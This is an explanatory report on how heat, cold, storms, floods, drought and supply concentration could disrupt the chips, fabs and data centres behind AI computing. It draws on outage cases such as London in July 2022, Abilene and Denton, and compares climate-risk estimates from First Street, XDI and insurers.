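# Could extreme weather, water shortage and energy disruption slow the growth of AI computing?

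## What does AI computing depend on, and where can the environment interrupt it?

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train AI models, run them for users and research new ones. It comes from specialised chips, called accelerators, working by the hundred thousand in data centres, which are large buildings with their own substations and cooling plant. A chip factory needs a steady supply of electricity and very clean water. A data centre has to release its heat into the outside air, even in hot weather. Drought, heat, storms, floods and fuel shortages can all disrupt parts of this supply chain. Whether a disruption slows AI development depends a good deal on which part is damaged.

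### The scale of the build-out

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of world electricity demand, and projects 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3%, in 2030. AI sites' consumption rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

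Individual sites have grown even more abruptly. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW). The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch's figures cover only the computing hardware; cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 40% at peak on its default assumptions. About one estimate in five misses the true value by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest site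 has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### From the mine to the server rack

The silicon in the Nvidia accelerators at Abilene began as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, which smelters reduce in electric furnaces. Other inputs are harder to obtain, though often not because they are scarce in the ground. Gallium has no deposits of its own; refiners recover traces of it from aluminium ore, and China does nearly all of this. Other countries could build refineries, but probably not within the months that a chipmaker's stocks would last. Fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, cool the wafers with helium, which comes from natural gas. A power shortage can therefore disrupt chip production by stopping the smelters, and a fuel crisis can disrupt it by reducing the supply of helium.

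Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a material that makes up a tiny share of a chip's cost can triple in price and hardly change the price of the chip, but production stops if the material becomes unavailable. The danger is therefore physical loss, which price data will tend to understate.

Wafer makers melt the purified silicon, pull a single crystal out of the melt over a day or more, and slice it into discs. A power cut while the crystal is forming can spoil it. The discs then go to a fab, where they spend several months going through hundreds of steps that print, etch and coat the circuits. The fab rinses them repeatedly with ultrapure water and must keep the air almost free of dust and at a fixed temperature and humidity. A short dip in voltage can ruin weeks of work.

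Replacing a fab takes far longer than repairing one. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that construction takes two to four years and sometimes more. It also reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, has run its 3-nanometre lines near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance, and that customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. (Smaller nanometre labels denote newer generations of the manufacturing process.) With so little spare capacity, a fab can't easily make up a month of lost production.

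An accelerator can't work without memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory fabs need water and steady power, just as TSMC's fabs do, and also take years to build. The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on one base, also in clean rooms that need reliable power. Packaging supply was about 20% short of demand in June 2026, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom*. Two more plants should be complete in 2028, and good yields will take at least another year. In May, CNAS judged that packaging was tight but easing, and that wafers and memory were worse constraints. The two accounts are compatible, and both suggest there is too little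 spare capacity to make up for the loss of a plant.

Server assembly is less vulnerable to environmental disruption. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron among the contract manufacturers that build the finished systems. The work needs little water, and the main risk is that ports, roads or airports close. Manufacturers can also relocate assembly. Foxconn, Wistron and two other Taiwanese firms are shifting AI server production to Texas.

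A data centre takes one to two years to build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the start of land clearing at the Abilene site to the end of May 2024. The first building, which has 103 MW of hardware and cost about $3.9 billion, was running sixteen months later, and the eighth probably started up around the start of November 2026. Bad weather can delay construction mostly in the early stages, when crews are moving earth and lifting steel outdoors. Once the roof is on, the work moves indoors, and Epoch AI assumes the building will be operating about 150 days later.

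Getting power to a data centre often takes longer than constructing the building. At Abilene, an existing 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, but the rest needed a new 1,000 MW substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. Slow grid connections have pushed other American developers towards on-site gas turbines. The IEA doubts that this is reliably quicker, because a site has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs and turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. An operator that lost a turbine or a large transformer to a storm would have to join the queue for a replacement.

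After that, the chip runs day and night. Some of its work could move elsewhere in an emergency. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates batch analysis as easy to shift in time or place and model training as hard, because training links thousands of accelerators so closely that they work as one machine.

### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling alone at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator. Clusters of AI chips now commonly exceed that limit, so operators pump liquid past the chips. In closed-loop liquid cooling, the same liquid circulates indefinitely, so the loop itself uses very little water. But the loop only carries the heat to the edge of the building, where a separate system has to release it outdoors.

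Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water to vapour in a tower. Evaporating a litre removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a 100 MW building that relied on evaporation alone would lose around 3.6 million litres a day at full load. Dry cooling passes the heat to the air through radiators and fans, often with refrigeration. It evaporates no water but needs more electricity in hot weather. Even if a data centre is described as having "closed-loop cooling", its water use depends on its outdoor cooling equipment.

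Water statistics also need care, because withdrawal and consumption are different measures. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. A power station that draws 100 litres from a river and puts 98 back, slightly warmer, has withdrawn 100 and consumed 2. It does little harm to other water users in a dry year, but it may have to shut down if the river falls below its intake. A data centre with evaporative cooling withdraws much less but consumes most of it. Yearly totals also hide the timing of demand, since heat pushes both water and electricity use towards their peak on the same few days.

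### Concentrated factories, scattered data centres

Akimitsu measured supplier concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of all suppliers' squared percentage market shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and the machines that print leading-edge circuits 10,000. The index is useful for assessing market power but can mislead about weather risk, which depends on where the plants are. A sole supplier with plants on three continents would score 10,000, even though a single storm would not stop all its production.

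Most factories that make leading-edge chips are in Taiwan, but published estimates of its share range from just over half to nine-tenths because they measure different things. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) reports older figures from the market analysts TrendForce. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives forecasts that draw on TrendForce and a Taiwanese research institute.

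| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, 2026 | about 90% | CNAS |
| Taiwan's share of capacity using extreme-ultraviolet light, early 2020s | 80% | van Gerven |
| Taiwan's share of capacity at 16/14 nanometres and below, early 2020s | 68% | van Gerven |
| Taiwan's share of capacity at 16 nanometres and below, forecast for 2030 | 56% | Tung |
| Taiwan's share of capacity at 6 nanometres and below, forecast for 2029 | 61% | Tung |
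| TSMC's share of advanced packaging, 2026 | 90% | Domino Theory |

The familiar 90% figure is TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, not Taiwan's. More than 90% of TSMC's capacity, and an even larger part of its advanced output, was in Taiwan in late 2025, so the island probably makes somewhat over four-fifths of the most advanced chips. All of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were there too. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, is arguing for the island's importance, but these numbers are reasonably consistent with the others. The projection that Taiwan will still hold about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 may already be a little high. It dates from January 2026, when the company planned to invest $165 billion in Arizona. By September, The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) gave the planned investment as $265 billion.

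The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used for AI comes mainly from South Korean companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market and Samsung had 33%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, they had 64% and 15%. Buyers now depend less on SK Hynix, but the two companies' combined share has risen from 79% to 83%. The American company Micron supplies the rest, but Taiwan is a core base for its HBM production, so buying from Micron shifts less of the supply away from East Asia than its nationality suggests.

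Data centres are more spread out than TSMC's main Taiwanese sites, which lie along the western side of an island less than 400 kilometres long, where one drought, typhoon or earthquake can affect several at once. The United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data centres' electricity use, according to IEA figures reported in The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), but each covers a very large area. The five biggest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all in the United States, in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that thirteen large US sites together held only about 15% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and no single storm could reach more than a few of them.

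### How a hazard becomes a loss

Risk analysts distinguish between the hazard, which is the damaging event, exposure, which is what lies in its path, and vulnerability, which is how badly the event would damage what is exposed. A data centre in a region with 45°C summers is exposed to heat, but it may not be very vulnerable if its designers chose cooling equipment for 48°C. The distinction matters because exposure is by far the easiest of the three to measure from a map, and a count of buildings in flood zones does not show how many have their switchgear on the ground floor. Acute hazards, such as storms and floods, break equipment or cut supplies within hours. Chronic hazards, such as persistent drought or rising temperatures, more often raise costs, limit how much equipment can run, or rule out a site before anyone builds on it.

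The effect of a loss also depends on whether it falls on the stock of compute (the chips already installed) or on the flow (the chips and data centres added in each period). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of the year had therefore been added during it. At a steady rate, the stock grew by almost a tenth each month.

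If a site with 5% of the world's compute shuts down for a week, the world loses about 0.1% of a year's computing and then regains its full capacity. If instead no new chips arrive for a month, the world's stock of compute ends the month about 9% smaller than it would have been at the 2025 growth rate. That shortfall lasts until factories produce more than they had planned, which they can't do if they are already running at full capacity. A complete stop is an extreme case, used here to keep the arithmetic simple. New capacity is still growing at nearly the 2025 rate, though. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it doubles every nine months.

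The environment can interrupt AI computing in three different ways. An outage idles installed chips, usually for hours or days, and does lasting harm only if it destroys them. A construction delay postpones when new chips can start running. A loss of chip supply means the chips don't exist, and spare floor space or electricity can't replace them.

The harm from a delay or a supply loss depends on what is scarcest at the time. When chips are short, a late building does limited harm because its chips can go to another site that has room. A missed chip shipment matters less when power and buildings are short, since some of the chips would have sat in a warehouse anyway. CNAS found that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 and that chips became the tighter one in 2026. The main constraint also varies by company. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while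 OpenAI's executives said a few months later that theirs had shifted from power to chips.

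## How do heat, cold and storms interrupt data centres in operation or under construction?

Hot weather can shut down a data centre even when all its computers work. If the cooling plant can't remove heat as fast as the chips produce it, the rooms warm up and operators soon have to switch off servers or risk damaging them.

### Why cooling fails on the hottest days

Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to equipment on the roof or beside the building, and this equipment releases it outdoors. Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so the equipment has to be hotter than the outside air unless it evaporates water.

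Cooling equipment needs the most electricity on hot days, when it has the least spare capacity. A plain radiator releases heat in proportion to the temperature difference between the hot liquid inside it and the outdoor air, so it releases less on a hotter day. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, compresses a refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air. On a hotter day the compressor works against a higher pressure, so the chiller moves less heat and draws more electricity, and it shuts down if the pressure exceeds a safety limit. The capacity of an evaporative tower depends on how much more water vapour the air can absorb, so a tower that cools adequately at a dry 40°C may not do so at a humid 33°C.

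Suppose a hall holds 10 MW of servers and has five outdoor radiators, designed for a maximum air temperature of 35°C. The cooling liquid reaches the radiators at 50°C. When the air is at 35°C, the liquid is 15 degrees hotter and each radiator releases 2.5 MW, so any four are enough. At 38°C the gap is only 12 degrees and each radiator releases 2 MW, so the hall needs all five and has no spare. If one breaks, operators must shut down a fifth of the servers.

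| Outdoor temperature | Servers shut down, all five radiators working | One broken | Two broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 38°C | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 41°C | 25% | 40% | 55% |

Real plants can lose more or less cooling capacity than this. Operators can recover some by letting the liquid run warmer, if the chips tolerate it. Radiators packed close together draw in one another's exhaust and lose more. Generally, though, a heatwave first uses up the spare capacity, and then a breakdown which that capacity would have covered in spring takes servers offline.

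### London, July 2022

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in the United Kingdom passed 40°C for the first time. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022) attributes a failure that day at one of the company's London data centres to several redundant cooling systems breaking down at the same time, combined with extraordinarily high outdoor temperatures.

The first alert, at 14:33 London time, concerned two cooling systems. At 16:06, partly to reduce the heat, Google stopped 42% of the London region's "preemptible" virtual machines, which are rented shares of a server that cost customers less because Google may stop them at any time. Attempts at repair failed during the afternoon, and the outdoor temperature was still above 35°C in the evening, according to ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*. At 18:05 engineers cut the power to the whole building. It held about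 35% of the virtual machines in its zone, one of three in the region.

Engineers restored cooling by 22:13, but customers waited until 12:28 the next day for their services. The interruption lasted 18 hours and 23 minutes. Engineers spent about the first four hours restoring cooling and the rest restarting systems in a safe order. Google staff also accidentally made the outage worse by diverting internal traffic away from all three zones instead of one, so some customers could not reach copies of their data in buildings that were working normally.

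Part of the cooling equipment at Oracle's London site developed a fault on the same day. In a status message quoted by TechRadar, Oracle blamed "unseasonal temperatures" and said it had powered down some infrastructure to prevent uncontrolled hardware failures. It reported the problem solved shortly after 10:00 the next morning, according to SLPI's *Heatwave forced Google and Oracle to shut down computers*. Both companies gave up hours of computing to protect their machines, which is usually worthwhile when replacement accelerators are scarce.

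The heatwave also knocked out two data centres belonging to Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, at a cost of £1.4 million. According to openDemocracy's *Tech meltdown caused by UK heatwave cost London hospital £1.4m*, a later review found that staff had tried to hose down an overheating air conditioner but couldn't find a tap.

### Heat and cooling failures in 2025 and 2026

The clearest heat case of 2026 also comes from hospitals. Portsmouth Hospitals University NHS Trust (2026) declared a critical incident on 24 June after several chillers failed in a heatwave, affecting its digital systems, operating theatres and scanners. The chillers were running again the next day, but the equipment was slow to cool in the hot weather, and the trust did not end the incident until 27 June. Digital Health's *NHS hospitals declare critical incidents as heat causes IT failures* (2026) reports cooling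 and computer failures at other English hospitals that week. Hospital computer rooms are a poor guide to a purpose-built AI campus, but the Portsmouth case confirms that heat can both cause a failure and prolong it.

Large cloud companies also had cooling failures, but the evidence linking them to weather is weaker. In May 2026 one of Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia overheated and lost power. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* lists SageMaker, Amazon's service for building AI models, among the affected products and reports that service at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was interrupted for roughly seven hours. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* attributes the event to a shortfall in the cooling system and does not mention hot weather.

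In July 2026, a three-millisecond dip in grid voltage stopped the cooling at a Dutch data centre that Google uses. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), the dip knocked out a chiller's controller, the water pumps stopped and did not restart, and building work had already disabled the backup cooling. Two hours and five minutes later, the hall was at 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines. Customers had disruptions for almost 15 hours. AI halls would probably overheat faster because they pack more power into each rack. According to *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds* (Robb, 2026), even a brief loss of cooling can make accelerators slow down or switch off.

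The best available list of outages in 2025 comes from the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and surveys their operators. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) describes ten of the year's worst publicly reported outages. Hot weather caused none of them. The only cooling failure began with a mistake during maintenance and led to an 11-hour stoppage that disrupted trading on CME Group's exchanges.

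### Cold weather and the Abilene outage

Cold air helps data centres shed heat, so the danger in winter comes mostly from freezing water. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, which can split a pipe, a valve or a radiator coil. Running servers keep the water warm, but water in the outdoor sections can freeze if a power cut stops the pumps or if a new building has few servers switched on. Antifreeze lowers the risk, but the mixture carries heat less well than pure water. Ice can also block fans and air inlets.

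In the most important reported case, winter weather in early 2026 disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at a campus in Abilene, Texas, and took several buildings offline for multiple days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, which retells earlier press reports. The developer Crusoe is building the campus for Oracle, which installs the chips there for OpenAI. The newsletter PowerStack dates the outage to January. Neither account explains which parts failed or whether anything froze.

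"Several buildings" probably overstates how much computing was lost. Epoch AI estimates that only two of the eight buildings were operating that winter, with 206 MW of hardware between them. If both stopped for three days, they would have lost 0.8% of a year's output. By November the campus had four times as much compute.

The outage became public in March, amid reports that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to add 600 MW at Abilene. In a statement on 9 March, quoted in part in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle called recent coverage of the site "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that two buildings were fully operational. The next day it added that any claim of a delay to the planned capacity was inaccurate. The quoted passages do not mention the January outage, and two buildings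 could well have been fully operational in March after a few days offline in January. The outage is therefore plausible, but the reports of it rely on unnamed sources, and no operator has published an incident report like Google's.

Weather seems to have had little to do with the decision to drop the expansion. Negotiations over finance had dragged on, and power for the extra buildings was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. Gardizy, a reporter at The Information, learned that OpenAI had turned the expansion down several weeks before the news broke. Still, the outage reportedly soured Crusoe's relations with Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware, or with OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

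### What a training run loses in an outage

OpenAI was using the Abilene buildings partly to train models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps, and without saved copies, a power cut could erase months of work. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of those numbers and the other data it needs to resume training. After an outage, engineers load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the steps that came after it.

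Saving takes time, so engineers must choose how often to do it. Suppose each save pauses training for *C* minutes, saves come every *T* minutes, and something breaks every *M* minutes on average. Saving takes up a fraction *C/T* of the time. After each breakdown, half an interval of work has to be repeated on average, which adds a fraction *T/2M*. The total time lost is smallest when *T* = √(2*CM*). If a save takes one minute and something breaks every 200 minutes, the best interval is 20 minutes, and saving and repeated work each take up 5% of the time.

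Donnellan and colleagues note that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs to deal with faulty components, so operators have to save their progress often regardless of the weather. If they saved a checkpoint every 20 minutes, a freeze that shut a site for three days would erase an average of ten minutes of finished work. Nearly all of the lost time would be the three days the chips were idle, plus the time needed to restart them.

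A company can shorten the delay by resuming the run at another site, but it needs a large enough cluster there and a copy of the checkpoint stored outside the affected building. The company would also have to interrupt whatever that cluster was doing. Checkpoints do much more to limit lost work than lost time, and the cost of an idle hour rises with the size of the site. This is one reason Donnellan and colleagues expect major power or cooling failures at training sites to be expensive even when no customer notices them.

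### Flood, wind and smoke

Floods damage electrical equipment most, especially switchgear, batteries or generators on a low floor. They can also cut off a building that stays dry. Bove (2026), in *This summer’s heat is a live stress test for data centers*, reports that during the Texas floods of 2025, some data centres had to run on diesel generators while repair crews could not get through. A generator runs only as long as its fuel lasts, so if blocked roads stop fuel deliveries, a power cut can lead to an outage days later.

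Wind and hail mostly damage the exposed parts of a data centre. An executive at the insurer Zurich lists roofs, cooling towers and solar panels, according to an American broadcaster cited in Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu*. If a storm wrecks the cooling towers, a site may have to shut down even if its servers are undamaged.

Wildfire smoke can interrupt a data centre many kilometres from the fire. Some buildings cool their servers with filtered outdoor air. Smoke clogs the filters, and operators who close the vents must rely on mechanical cooling, often in hot weather. Smoke might also trigger the very sensitive detectors that many sites now use against battery fires. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share of outages caused by fire-suppression systems rose by six percentage points from 2024 to 2025. They suspect that some of these systems went off by accident,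 but they don't connect the increase with wildfires.

### How many outages does weather cause?

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) drew online replies from more than 800 data-centre owners and operators in April and May 2026. Of those who answered the question about outages, 47% reported one with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. One in ten of these organisations rated its worst outage as serious or severe.

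Power problems were the main cause of 56% of respondents' most recent impactful outages, and no other cause exceeded 13%. Only 85 people answered this question, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The rise from 45% in 2025 may be due to chance.

Uptime does not list weather as a cause because it classifies an outage by the equipment that failed. It also does not count grid failures as a cause, because it expects a resilient data centre to have its own power supply. If a storm cuts the grid and a generator then fails to start, Uptime records the outage as a power problem. If a chiller fails at 40°C, it would presumably record a cooling problem. These figures therefore don't show whether weather causes a small or considerable share of serious outages.

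In an Uptime survey in early 2026, 5% of respondents who had experienced major network outages named weather among the most common causes, though each could choose up to three. Lawrence (2021), in *Extreme weather affects nearly half of data centers*, reports an older Uptime survey that asked about weather directly. In it, 45% of respondents had faced extreme weather that threatened their operations, and 8.8% had suffered an outage or significant disruption because of it. The 8.8% is a share of respondents, so it does not measure weather's share of outages, but the two figures suggest that about four in five of those threatened avoided serious trouble. Uptime Institute's *December 2025 Sustainability and Climate Change Survey* (2025) also covers responses to extreme weather and had 1,054 participants, but only subscribers can see the results.

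All of these surveys rely on what respondents remember and choose to disclose. Uptime rates the surveys' accuracy as fair to good. It rates its separate collection of public reports, which recorded 122 outages in 2025, as poor, because news and social media mostly cover failures that affect consumers. An outage could stop a training cluster for days and not appear in that collection.

Few of the respondents run large AI sites, and Donnellan and colleagues say little is yet known about how often those sites fail. Some operators built them quickly, to designs like those of bitcoin mines and with little backup equipment, although newer sites seem to have more.

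### Building in bad weather: Denton

In the summer of 2025, heavy rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete at a data centre site in Denton, north of Dallas, and delayed construction by about 60 days. The site's owner, Core Scientific, is converting and extending a former bitcoin mine there for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. CoreWeave planned to lease the 260 MW of capacity to OpenAI. TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* takes this account from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on people familiar with the project.

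Denton's completion date slipped by several months, only partly because of the weather. After rain had put Denton behind schedule, CoreWeave's partners also revised the designs of some of their data centres, in Texas and elsewhere. Core Scientific had disclosed weather delays and design changes meant to get better performance from the chips. If the 60-day figure is right, weather caused about two months of the delay, and the revisions probably caused much of the rest.

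In November the Denton site had only a few racks of servers. By the end of December it had more than 16,000 accelerators running, including over 2,000 that came online in a single day, according to internal messages described in TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI*. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) puts the site's capacity at 67 MW at the end of December, 131 MW by early March and 262 MW in July 2026. OpenAI agreed to later start dates for its contracts, and CoreWeave said it would lose no revenue.

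The disruption at Denton drew less attention than the one at Abilene but may well have prevented more computing. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. The finished Denton site has about 253,000 of them, and the two Abilene buildings had 255,000. Three days without Abilene would mean a loss of about 0.8 million chip-days, whereas a 60-day delay to all of Denton would mean a loss of about 15 million, or twenty times as much. The Denton figure is an upper limit, because some of the capacity did not depend on the concrete work and CoreWeave may have been able to use some of the chips elsewhere during the delay.

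### Weather compared with other causes of delay

Data-centre delays extended well beyond places with bad weather. In November 2025, The Information's *AI Infrastructure* reported that builders had been saying for months that many gigawatt-size AI sites were behind schedule. No published tally divides the delays by cause, so any comparison of causes has to rely on individual cases and industry complaints.

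Waiting for power usually delays projects longer than rain does. The proposed extension at Abilene faced a wait of about a year for electricity, roughly six times as long as the weather delay at Denton. Generators, transformers, switchgear and backup batteries are also scarce worldwide, according to Donnellan and colleagues, which has led some owners to buy second-hand parts or turn to suppliers with no track record in data centres. They believe these substitutes have already contributed to several failures. Finance can stop a project altogether, and the difficult negotiations at Abilene ended without a lease.

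Severe weather causes about a third of the insurer Zurich's losses on US data centres under construction, according to The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026). But this kind of policy mainly covers physical damage, so a late grid connection would add little to these losses.

Delays from different causes also overlap. Two months of rain delay a site's opening by two months only if everything else is ready on time. If the substation is a year away, builders can often catch up on the concrete before the power arrives. Weather will matter more as companies get better at securing power and equipment early, because builders will have less time to catch up after bad weather.

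## How much data-centre capacity is exposed, and why do the estimates differ?

On 18 June 2026, two companies that sell climate-risk analysis published very different measures of the danger to data centres. First Street's *Climate risk in global data center markets* (2026) put 79% of the world's capacity in markets with elevated flood, wind or wildfire risk, and 54% in markets with heat or drought stress. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) rated 154 of 2,595 planned data centres, or 6%, as high risk. Most of the gap arises because First Street measured how much capacity lies in regions with dangerous weather, while XDI rated each building by how much damage the weather would probably do to it.

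### First Street's count of whole markets

First Street started with 97 markets that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield tracks. Some are cities, such as London and Bangkok, and others are as large as Virginia or the two Carolinas together. It compared each market's weather with fixed thresholds. A market has elevated acute risk if flooding deeper than 10 centimetres affects at least 7.5% of the area, or if average maximum wind speeds reach 55 miles an hour (89 km/h). Wildfire also counts as an acute risk, but the report gives no threshold for it. A market has chronic stress if it has at least 50 days a year above 90°F (32°C) or droughts of at least 15 consecutive weeks. First Street calls these thresholds validated, but it does not compare outage rates in markets above and below them.

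First Street counts all of a market's capacity as exposed once the market crosses any one threshold. Suppose a market has 1,000 MW of data centres spread evenly over its area, and 8% of the land floods. About 80 MW stand on land that floods, but First Street counts all 1,000 MW. The exposed capacity is arguably more than 80 MW, because floods can also cut off dry buildings, but few floods would disrupt all 1,000 MW.

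| Region | Flood, wind or wildfire | Heat or drought |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 86% | 50% |
| Asia-Pacific | 60% | 89% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 25% | 46% |
| World | 79% | 54% |

Press accounts have muddled these figures. Musselwhite (2026), in *79% of global data centre capacity exposed to elevated climate risk*, leads with the 79% total for acute hazards but gives regional figures only for heat and drought, so a reader could easily conclude that Asia-Pacific has the worst flood and storm exposure. *Insurers eye data centre climate threats*, in Insurance Business, calls the 54% "a further" share, but the two percentages add to 133%, so at least 33% of capacity must be in markets that cross both kinds of threshold. Bove includes heatwaves among the hazards behind the 79%, but First Street counts heat only in the 54%.

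The world totals also give the Americas a large weight. They match the regional figures only if the Americas hold about four-fifths of the capacity that First Street counted. Zurich North America's *Data center risks right now* (2026) puts the United States' share of world capacity at 40 to 45%. If the Americas had 45% and the other two regions split the rest equally, the acute figure would fall to about 62% and the chronic figure would rise to about 60%.

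First Street ranks London second on its list of the least risky markets, yet its own example of heat disrupting data centres is London in July 2022. These are consistent because London has few very hot days, which gave engineers less reason to design its cooling plant for them. A ranking of hazards doesn't measure that kind of vulnerability.

### XDI's estimate of damage to each building

XDI took the locations of planned data centres from a commercial directory and modelled the effects of floods, wind, tropical cyclones, forest fires, landslides and several other hazards at each one. It then estimated each building's average annual damage as a percentage of the cost of replacing it. XDI rates 1% or more as high risk, 0.2% to 1% as moderate and anything lower as low.

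Suppose a building would cost $1 billion to replace, and its only hazard is a 2% chance each year of a flood that would do $500 million of damage. The expected damage is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million a year. That is 1% of the replacement cost, which puts the building on the high-risk line. In most years it would suffer no damage, but over 30 years it would have a 45% chance of at least one such flood. If the owner moved the electrical equipment to a higher floor, and the same flood then did only $100 million of damage, the expected damage would fall to $2 million a year. That is 0.2% of the replacement cost, at the bottom of the moderate band.

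XDI leaves out the servers, which usually cost more than the building. Zurich North America estimates that a 100 MW AI site costs $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion to build, plus $2.5 billion or more for chips, servers and networking. If the flood in the example also ruined half of $2.5 billion in equipment, the expected loss would rise from $10 million to $35 million a year, but XDI's rating would stay the same.

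The rating also depends on how well the developer builds. Few developers publish their engineering specifications, so XDI rated each site twice, once with a low-resilience design and once with an advanced one. The total of 154 is based on the low-resilience design for every site. In the United States, 69 of 1,562 planned sites (4%) are high risk with the low-resilience design, compared with about 1% with the advanced design. In Thailand, the number falls from five of nine sites to three. All six sites in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, on France's Atlantic coast, are high risk with either design because of coastal flooding. XDI describes the advanced design as an achievable benchmark and makes no claim about what developers are building.

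Some of its country rankings rely on very few buildings. Switzerland comes third in the world because one of its three planned sites is high risk.

The 6% excludes heat, because heat usually stops a data centre without damaging the building. XDI rates heat risk separately, against a strict standard of no more than 1.6 hours of downtime a year. By that measure, at least three-quarters of the planned sites in Brazil, India, Mexico, Indonesia and Spain are at high risk. XDI gives a whole country a "high" rating if even one of its sites has one, so the rating for the United States could in principle be due to a single site out of 1,562.

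XDI also defines extreme heat relative to each place's usual climate, whereas First Street counts days above a fixed temperature. This probably explains why XDI's 30 worst states and provinces for heat include Montana and Wyoming but not Texas or Arizona.

### Why the estimates diverge

First Street weights existing data centres by capacity, while XDI counts every planned site equally, whether it will draw 10 MW or 1,000. The estimates probably differ mostly because of the size of the area used as a unit in each study. Insurers' estimates fall between those of First Street and XDI.

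*Insuring AI* (2026), by the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared existing and planned US capacity with weather records for each county. It found that about 40% of this capacity could be in places that have tornadoes strong enough to damage buildings on at least three days a year, and more than a quarter in places that have large hail as often. The insurer MS Amlin, whose figures Musselwhite reports, assessed exposure by state rather than by county.

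| Source | Area judged | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Street | Market | Flood, wind or wildfire above a threshold | 79% of world capacity |
| Musselwhite, for MS Amlin | US state | High risk of severe thunderstorms | 51% of planned US projects |
| Swiss Re | US county | Three or more tornado days a year | about 40% of US capacity |
| Swiss Re | US county | Three or more large-hail days a year | over 25% of US capacity |
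| XDI | Site | Expected damage of 1% a year, low-resilience design | 6% of planned sites worldwide |

These studies test for different hazards, so the table doesn't prove that assessing smaller areas always gives smaller figures. But the pattern makes sense, because a tornado damages a narrow strip of land. A county with three tornado days a year can contain many buildings that no tornado will ever hit.

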